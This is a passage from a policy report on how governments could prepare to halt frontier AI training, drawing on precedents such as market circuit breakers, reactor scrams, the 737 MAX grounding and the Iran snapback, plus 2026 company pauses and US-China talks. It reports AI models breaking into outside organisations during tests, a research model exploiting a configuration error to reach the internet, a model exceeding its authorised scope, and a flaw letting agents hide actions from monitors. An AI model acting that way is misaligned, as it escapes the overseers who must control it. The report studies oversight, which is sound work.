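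The calculation depends on knowing where the dangerous level is, and people don't know that. An early trigger would also rely on weaker evidence, so it would produce more false alarms. The political problem may be harder. Barnett and colleagues fear that governments may not become concerned enough to consider a halt until after an emergency, which would be too late for an early trigger.

Automation could remove some of the delay. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI system monitors other AI systems, so detecting a problem and stopping the agents involved could take minutes. An automatic stop would save the days listed in the stage table for agreeing on and issuing an order.

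But OpenAI's system covers only its own agents, and OpenAI decides what counts as severe. It would not stop OpenAI from training a successor at full speed, and it would not restrict competitors. An automatic brake on training could use a similar design, with a government setting the threshold. Companies would be much more willing to accept a brake that stopped a run for three days than for a year, and with weekly doubling a three-day delay would be useful. Officials would have to decide what to do next within those three days.

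### Designing for breakout time

The other reply is to keep AI far enough from danger that even a slow response would come in time. A proposal from September 2026 takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose limits aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. If Iran broke the limits, other governments would have about a year to notice and respond.

For AI, the proposal would set the limit according to how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. The proposal calls for this breakout time to be at least two to three years. The margin is wide because nobody can estimate breakout time well. If governments aimed for three years and were badly wrong, they might have only one year, whereas aiming for one year might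 leave them with four months.

Breakout time depends on two things, the distance to the dangerous level and the speed at which a cheat could cover it:

breakout time = doublings still needed × days per doubling.

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 122 days, it doubles about six times in two years. To leave a breakout time of two years, the best permitted model could then do tasks only 1/64 as long as those a dangerous model could do. If limits on chips made a cheat's progress four times slower, task length would double only one and a half times in two years, and the best permitted model could do tasks about a third as long as the dangerous model's. The proposal makes the same trade, since a stronger permitted model with fewer chips allowed could leave the same breakout time as a weaker one with more. The Iran deal likewise limited both the country's stock of enriched uranium and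 the centrifuges it could use to enrich more.

The comparison with uranium enrichment is weaker in one respect, because a better AI model helps to build the next one, while enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. The last part of a breakout may therefore take much less time than the first. With weekly doubling, two years would contain 104 doublings, and no permitted model could be weak enough to make a breakout take that long. A breakout design must hold permitted models below the level at which they could do AI research unaided, so that a cheat never reaches that speed.

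The proposal estimates that AI is one to two years from fully improving itself. Freezing development at today's level would therefore not leave the target of two to three years before a cheat could reach that point, so the proposal suggests deleting the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest. But openly published models are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall them. A cheat who started from one would need about 18 to 32 months at the present pace, so deletion might not achieve even the two-year minimum without strict limits on chips as well.

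Deletion would also take away products that people already use. Most proposals for a halt avoid this, which is a large part of their appeal. This proposal would lower the permitted level again if somebody leaked a better training method, so customers might lose another model every few years. Nobody can yet prove to a rival government that a company has deleted every copy.

A slower design is possible if governments can find violations quickly, because the breakout time only has to be longer than the response time, with a margin for error. In Gan's example, inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project still had two months to stop it before it caught up with the leader. Even the unprepared government in the table would need only 31 days for the four stages after noticing. Better inspection would let governments permit stronger models, so spending on verification could keep customers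 from losing products.

These limits protect a halt that has already begun. A government that has prepared the means to halt but has not ordered a halt has only the breakout time left on the day it acts. If AI is then a year from the dangerous level, an 84-day response leaves about nine months to negotiate with other countries. If a company's systems are already doubling in capability every week, they will be 4,096 times as capable by the end of the 84 days.

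## Standby halts in finance, aviation, nuclear affairs and biology

No government has halted frontier AI development, so nobody knows how long a halt would take. But exchanges and regulators have stopped trading, flights and research at short notice, and their records show how these halts start, how they end and what goes wrong. Governments have also kept a few options ready for years before deciding whether to use them, which is what supporters of a prepared halt want for AI.

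### Stock markets that stop themselves

American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. These rules automatically stop all trading when prices fall too far in a day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

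In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the 7% breaker tripped four times in ten days. The times and closing figures below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms. The lowest points come from the *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, made the rules permanent.

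| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time. Every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halts, and the exchanges cancelled them.

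It is less clear that the halts calmed investors. The working group concluded that they did, but the SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually settle after the opening anyway. The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no harm. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thinks the market would probably have coped without them. The exchanges' trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, takes a more favourable view in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

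Regulators have had to keep changing the trigger for stock market circuit breakers. The 1988 rules halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the trigger in 1997, but the breaker still tripped that October on a 4.5% fall, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt. Regulators then switched to percentages, with the first level at 10%, and lowered it to 7% after a sudden 9% fall in May 2010 failed to trip it.

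The Dow trigger became too strict as the market grew, whereas a compute limit on AI training, set at a fixed number of FLOP, would become too lax as methods improve. Market regulators took nine years to correct the Dow trigger, even though they could see the index every day.

The exchanges also rehearse halts. The organisations that distribute market data run four tests a year, and each exchange must join at least two. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the real halts.

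A similar drill for AI would be cheap. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping a training run on 100,000 chips for an hour would cost $200,000. Four such drills a year would cost $800,000, plus the cost of the time needed to restart the run.

### The limit that sped up selling

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The breaker closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports that the same levels would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer.

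Traders who had just seen the 5% halt knew that a further two-point fall would shut them out until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once. Their selling then brought the second halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a model in which investors dislike being stuck with shares they cannot sell. As the limit approaches, fewer people are willing to hold shares through a halt, so the price must fall further to attract buyers. Trading data for contracts on the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2020 broadly fit the model, with prices swinging more sharply as the market neared a limit.

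The Chinese data support the same conclusion. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations from the two days and found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared its limits. The effect was stronger near the limit that closed the market for the day than near the one that paused it for 15 minutes. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment to news.

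China's market had other reasons to fall that week, including the approaching end of a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders. A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main cause, though its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The American working group saw no magnet effect in March 2020, because the index settled at levels that had little to do with the 7% and 13% limits. This is weak evidence, because where prices settle after a halt does not show whether traders hurried to trade before it.

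An AI developer that expects a halt is in a similar position to the Chinese traders. The halt would freeze every developer where it stood, so one that was behind a rival would have a reason to finish its next model before the halt. The Chinese results suggest that companies would rush less before a short halt than before a long one, and that the threshold for a long halt should be well above the threshold for a short one. China left two percentage points between its thresholds, while the United States leaves six.

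Chen would also rather have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading than rely on price alone, because a market can fall 7% while working normally. The equivalent for AI would be to treat a large training run as a reason to look closely, and to require some evidence of danger before a long halt.

### Reactors that shut down in seconds

A scram is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by pushing control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Sensors can start one automatically, or an operator can order it, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that the rods are fully inserted within a few seconds. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants have comparable shutdown systems.

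Reactor designers use several sensors so that one faulty instrument can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. In a common arrangement, four sensors work in two pairs, and the reactor shuts down if at least one sensor in each pair signals danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real problem. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false shutdown falls to about 0.04%, and the chance of a missed one to about 0.02%. Requiring an AI model to fail two tests before a halt reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing a dangerous model. Four tests arranged like the sensors would reduce both errors if they did not share the same flaws.

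American reactors scram, or shut down rapidly, often enough for regulators to learn from it. The website NukeWorker counts 779 scrams from 2011 to November 2026 in *Operating Reactor Scrams*, based on NRC reports, 464 of them automatic. The recent average is 41 a year, or about one per reactor every two years. Reactors took about 11 days on average to return to 95% of full power. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor produced nothing for those 11 days, it would lose about $10.6 million in sales at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Owners accept such losses as an ordinary cost of running a reactor.

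On 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Both breakers that should have released the control rods stuck, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report*. The automatic system had probably failed three days earlier too, but nobody noticed because an operator had pressed the manual control at almost the same moment. The NRC then told all operators to set up procedures for finding out why a reactor had shut down, and how its safety equipment had responded, before restarting it (NRC's *Generic Letter 83-28* (1983)). A regulator who checked only that an AI company had stopped, and not which mechanism stopped it, could miss a failed mechanism as Salem's staff did.

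At Fukushima, a successful shutdown did not prevent a meltdown. TEPCO, the plant's owner, reports in its *Accident Review* that the three running reactors shut down automatically as designed when the earthquake struck in March 2011. The tsunami then disabled the power and cooling equipment. Fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it melted in all three reactors, according to lecture slides from ICTP, an international physics centre in Trieste. Similarly, after a halt on AI training, somebody would still have to guard any dangerous model that already existed.

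### Clearing American airspace

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. At about 9:25, the FAA's command centre stopped all departures. About 20 minutes later, after news that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon, Sliney ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport.

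The 9/11 Commission called the order to land all aircraft unprecedented. Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft without an accident, and the airspace was clear soon after 12:15 p.m., two and a half hours after the order. More than 200 flights from abroad landed in Canada instead. The United States and Canada had grounded civilian flights for several hours in air-defence exercises between 1960 and 1962, but few controllers working in 2001 could have remembered them.

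The FAA could act so quickly because its controllers were already talking to almost every pilot, pilots are used to obeying them, and landing early was a small burden for each pilot. But the order came about an hour after the first crash, when the hijackers had already taken over all four aircraft. It may have stopped other attacks, though nobody has shown that more were planned for that day.

Commercial flights began to return on 13 September under new security rules. Reagan National Airport, close to the White House and the Pentagon, stayed shut until October. Congress gave the airlines up to $5 billion in compensation and $10 billion in loan guarantees. The halt accounted for only part of this aid, because passengers stayed away for months afterwards.

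### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart. Lion Air Flight 610 killed 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed 157 on 10 March 2019. In both accidents, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in March 2019, and the European Union's followed a day later. The FAA, which had certified the design, said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. By then most of the world's fleet was already grounded.

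After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX 135 days after the crash, too late to prevent a second one that killed 157 people. Officials waited until then even though they had a wreck, a flight recorder and a numerical forecast, which is unusually good evidence for a decision of this kind.

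The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. It also had to separate some wiring, and airlines had to train pilots in simulators and make a test flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews, which took two months longer. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

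Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. It had kept building the aircraft for most of 2019 and had about 400 finished ones that it could not deliver. This is a small, harmless version of compute overhang, since the halt stopped airlines from using the aircraft but did not stop Boeing from building them. Since the repair, no 737 MAX has crashed because of the fault that led to the grounding.

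The FAA's delay mattered less because other countries' regulators could keep the aircraft out of their own airspace. A training run stays in the country where the chips are, so a foreign government could refuse the finished model, but it would have to rely on the developer's own government to stop the training.

The FAA was much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a different version, the MAX 9, during an Alaska Airlines flight. The agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved inspections that let them return within three weeks. The fault was easier to see, but the agency had also learned that hesitating could be dangerous.

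### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals through the air. It acted after American laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. It also asked scientists who already had federal funding, or who used private money, to pause such work voluntarily.

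The pause was to last until the government had a policy for weighing the risks and benefits of such work. An advisory board and a contractor studied the question, and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a new review process in December 2017, 38 months after the pause began.

Agencies could grant exceptions for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to press reports at the end of the pause, 10 of the 21 affected projects had received exceptions. Some of these involved animals needed to test MERS treatments. The exceptions made the pause easier for researchers to accept, but they also allowed almost half of the stopped projects to resume before anyone had agreed on rules for them.

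Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that it did not cover bat coronavirus work that the agency funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the American group EcoHealth Alliance. NIH required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, so it relied on them to tell it when they had reached the limit. NIH later said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result that crossed this limit. EcoHealth disputed this.

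The first pause lasted more than three years but did not settle the main question of definition. The new process kept the wording "reasonably anticipated". Government auditors found in 2023 that the department had never clearly defined the phrase, and the review panel had considered only three projects. President Trump ordered another funding pause for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025.

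The pause cost little and was simple to enforce because scientists needed the government's money. Federal officials could stop a grant without going to court or inspecting a laboratory. Frontier AI companies raise their money privately, so the government cannot halt their work by withholding funds.

### Keeping the ability to test nuclear weapons

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing after a test in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Congress had voted for a nine-month moratorium, and President Clinton extended it. But his administration decided to keep the ability to resume testing within two to three years, in case a weapon developed a fault or another country broke the moratorium.

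An earlier moratorium explains the caution. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests prepared in secret. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks later, but needed almost eight months to begin its own large series in the atmosphere.

Readiness to resume nuclear testing after 1992 depended mainly on people. The US government kept the Nevada site, some equipment and a programme of smaller experiments that use plutonium without setting off a chain reaction, but the engineers and scientists who had prepared full tests were retiring. In 2002 the Energy Department's inspector general warned that the department might not be able to meet its own deadline for resuming tests. Congress then required the department to be able to test at 18 months' notice by October 2006,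 but the committees that control spending opposed this and cut the funding. The government later returned to a notice period of two to three years.

In the mid-2000s, test readiness had its own budget of around $20 million a year. That excluded site upkeep and the multibillion-dollar programme that keeps weapons scientists employed, without which the $20 million would have bought very little.

The US government's 2018 plan for its nuclear stockpile gave three estimates of how long it would take to prepare a nuclear test. A simple explosion with few instruments would take 6 to 10 months if officials waived many of the usual procedures. A test to answer a scientific question about the stockpile would take two to three years, and a test to develop a new weapon about five. A government that claims to be ready to halt AI training should likewise say what it is ready to do. It might be able to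 telephone five companies within a day but still need two years to show a rival that nobody else was training.

The ability to halt AI development would probably decay faster than the ability to test nuclear weapons did. The physics of a 1992 bomb has not changed, so the knowledge of engineers from that time remains useful, but an inspector who learned to recognise AI training on the chips of 2026 might not recognise it on those of 2030. Regular small inspections would keep inspectors in practice, as the smaller experiments do for weapons scientists.

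### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council gave the deal's parties a way to restore the sanctions. Normally any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. Under the "snapback" procedure, if a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution and so force the sanctions back, but it could not veto their return.

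The United States tried to use the snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because they no longer considered the United States a party to the deal, and the Council did not restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. Only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned a month later.

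The snapback worked legally as its designers intended, despite opposition from Russia and China, but it did much less to restrain Iran. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal. In 2023 an American defence official estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit. Russia and China declared the snapback invalid, and without their support the sanctions lost much of their force.

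The European governments waited six years after Iran's first breaches to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions, partly because they hoped to save the deal and would lose their leverage once they used it. They acted when they did largely because the snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. An expiry date on a power to halt AI development would protect companies from a permanent emergency power, but it might similarly push officials to use the power in its last weeks, whether or not the danger was then at its worst.

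The automatic return of restrictions is the feature most worth copying. In an AI agreement, limits on training could return 30 days after a serious complaint unless the members voted to keep them lifted, so no single country could protect a violator by blocking a decision. This rule would also let one hostile member start a halt, which is why the Iran deal allowed only its own parties to file a complaint.

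### How the cases compare

| Case | What starts it | Time to take effect | How it ends | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US circuit breakers | Index falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Seconds | After 15 minutes, or the next day | Small | Halts trading reliably, calming effect unproven |
| China's circuit breaker | Index moves 5% or 7% | Seconds | After 15 minutes, or the next day | Faster selling | Regulator dropped it after four trading days |
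| Reactor scram | Sensors or an operator | Seconds | When staff understand the cause | About 11 days of reduced output | Very reliable, but leaves hot fuel to cool |
| US airspace, 2001 | FAA manager's order | 2.5 hours | After two days, with new security rules | Part of the $5 billion for airlines | Cleared the sky after all four hijackings |
| 737 MAX | Regulators' orders | Within 3 days of the second crash | After 20 months in the US, with a redesign | Over $18 billion for Boeing | Fixed the fault, one crash too late |
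| Virus research | White House decision | At once for new grants | After 38 months, with a new review process | Delayed research | Stopped some work, left definitions vague |
| Readiness for nuclear tests | President's order | 6 months to 5 years | No fixed end | About $20 million a year, plus the weapons programme | Capacity survived but slowed as staff retired |
| Iran snapback | Complaint by a party to the deal | 30 days | Council vote | Little to keep ready | Sanctions returned, too late to stop enrichment |

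The fastest halts have a measurable trigger and end quickly. When someone has to judge the evidence and the halt would have large downsides, officials tend to wait, as the FAA did in 2018 and European governments did after 2019. How fast the halt could be carried out made little difference in those two cases, because the delay came before anyone ordered it.

### What makes AI harder to halt

Most of these halts apply to known places under one authority. The exchanges share one set of rules, the NRC knows where every American reactor is, and the FAA could reach every pilot by radio. Halting a training run at a large American company would be fairly similar. A worldwide halt would be much closer to the Iranian case, where the halt achieved least, with several governments, secret sites and no common authority.

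A halt in one industry also usually binds all competitors at once. When trading stops, no exchange can take another's business, although Boeing's grounding did not stop airlines from flying Airbus aircraft. If American AI companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would benefit.

Restarting is routine in the other fields. A market reopens after 15 minutes because nobody expects the halt to fix what caused the fall. A reactor restarts when engineers have found the fault, and the MAX returned when Boeing had repaired a known one. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that aviation regulators can calculate risk from past accidents and known ways of failing, whereas an advanced AI model may fail in ways that nobody has seen. Engineers cannot show that they have repaired a fault they have not identified, so an AI halt could not end the way the MAX's did.

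A reactor also becomes less dangerous after it is shut down. Its fuel gives off about 7% of the reactor's full heat right after shutdown and less than 1% a day later. A halt on AI training, by contrast, gets easier to break as methods improve. Iran's enrichment programme is again the closest match, since its engineers built better centrifuges during negotiations.

A reactor's control rods cannot resist the operator, but AI companies can resist a halt by lobbying, suing and moving their work abroad. A sufficiently capable AI system might also deceive the people trying to stop it. None of the eight cases provides evidence about that problem, though a halt that began before anyone built such a system would avoid it.

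Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft treaty, uses arms control as a precedent but lists where it falls short. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. People agree that nuclear and biological weapons are dangerous but do not yet agree that AI is. The same improvements that make AI more useful can also make it more dangerous, whereas warheads have no civilian use.

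More money is also at stake in AI than there was in CFCs, the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Scher compares the worldwide CFC market, worth about $10 billion when countries agreed to the phase-out in 1987, with Nvidia, whose shares were worth about $4 trillion in 2025. These figures measure different things, the size of a market and the value of a company, and Scher himself puts the difference between the industries at only about 30 times.

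AI might be easier to halt than nuclear weapons. A country that builds nuclear weapons gains power over its rivals, but Scher argues that a country that builds a superintelligence it cannot control would destroy itself along with everyone else. If leaders believed this, each would want their country to stop even if its rivals did not. But they would have to believe it before a disaster, and a warning may not be enough. The FAA had a written forecast of further 737 MAX crashes and still let the plane fly.

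## Whether governments and companies would use the halt

A president asked to halt frontier training would face much the same choice as the FAA did. The losses to companies and investors would be certain and immediate, experts would dispute the danger, and rivals might keep training. If companies and foreign governments expect the president to back down, the means to halt will not deter them.

Whether preparation is worthwhile depends heavily on whether governments and companies would use the halt. The earlier example assumed that preparing raises a halt's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Suppose a prepared halt would work 60% of the time once somebody ordered it, and an unprepared one never would. Preparation then adds 20 points only if there is a one-in-three chance that somebody orders the halt when it is needed. If that chance is 5%, preparation adds 3 points and is only just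 worthwhile.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a company promises to pause if one of its models proves dangerous (all figures are invented). The promise is worth $2 billion, because it makes customers, staff and regulators trust the company more. There is a 10% chance that a model will prove dangerous. Pausing would then cost $10 billion if rivals carried on, while breaking the promise would cost $4 billion in lost trust.

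A company that makes the promise and keeps it gains $2 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion on average, so an honest company should make it. But once a model proves dangerous, the company already has its $2 billion. It can lose $10 billion by pausing or $4 billion by continuing, so it continues. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan beforehand but not when the time comes to carry it out. Outsiders can do the same calculation, so they may not trust the promise.

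The calculation leaves out the harm the model might do to everyone else. A company that cared about that harm would accept a more expensive pause, unless it believed a rival would soon build the same model anyway.

The company would keep its promise to pause if rivals paused too and its loss fell to $3 billion. It would also pause if breaking the promise cost more than $10 billion, or if someone else made the decision. A government is in a similar position, with markets and voters in place of customers.

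### What companies promised and what they did

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous models. The company had earlier committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). So Anthropic dropped the promise for the situations in which pausing would most hurt its competitive position. Changing the policy in advance is more honest than breaking the promise in an emergency, but a close race is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

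Anthropic paused some work that summer, though no promise required it to. After its models broke into outside organisations during tests, it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI stopped work several times. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let individual projects resume under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards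 a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks.

During the August pause, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

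OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September.

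| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
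| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | Public release of one model | Still held back on 18 November |

Outsiders had little means of checking any of this. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may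 review decisions about whether a model can advance, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees those decisions (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)).

These pauses do show that a company will stop valuable work when its own systems misbehave. OpenAI speaks of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

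But the pauses required much less sacrifice than a general halt would. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about a tenth of the eight-month American lead over China. They ended when engineers had repaired faults they could find, and OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The company also had selfish reasons to pause, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. The pauses therefore don't show whether OpenAI would stop for a year if it had to.

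The August pause did not fix the problem either. The September escape came 23 days after the largest run restarted. If a halt had to last until researchers learned how to control a much more capable system, there might be no repair to wait for, and none of the 2026 pauses tested whether a company would accept such a halt.

### What Washington and Beijing said

President Trump opposed a slowdown for most of the autumn. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, he phoned Nvidia's chief executive and said of the fears about AI that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House ten days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

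China had also rejected the call. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei does want the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China, so the suspicion is understandable. But in the same period, China's cyberspace regulator updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to monitor whether AI could escape human control. Beijing seems to object more to a slowdown on American terms than to the idea that AI could be dangerous.

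*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The September summit produced a plan for further meetings and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Describing the plan in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

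Nothing in that plan would slow anyone's training. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the alert channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

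After the talks, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not restrict development even if both sides kept it.

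On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super", but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A long halt on frontier training could easily wipe trillions of dollars off share prices, so a company that heard the remark would conclude that Trump would not order a halt, or would lift it once markets fell.

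On the other hand, Trump's position can change. He moved from "hoax" to "joint guardrails" in less than ten weeks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If Chan is right about the effect of that confidence, Trump may become less willing to cooperate as China catches up. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

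### Voters and the new Congress

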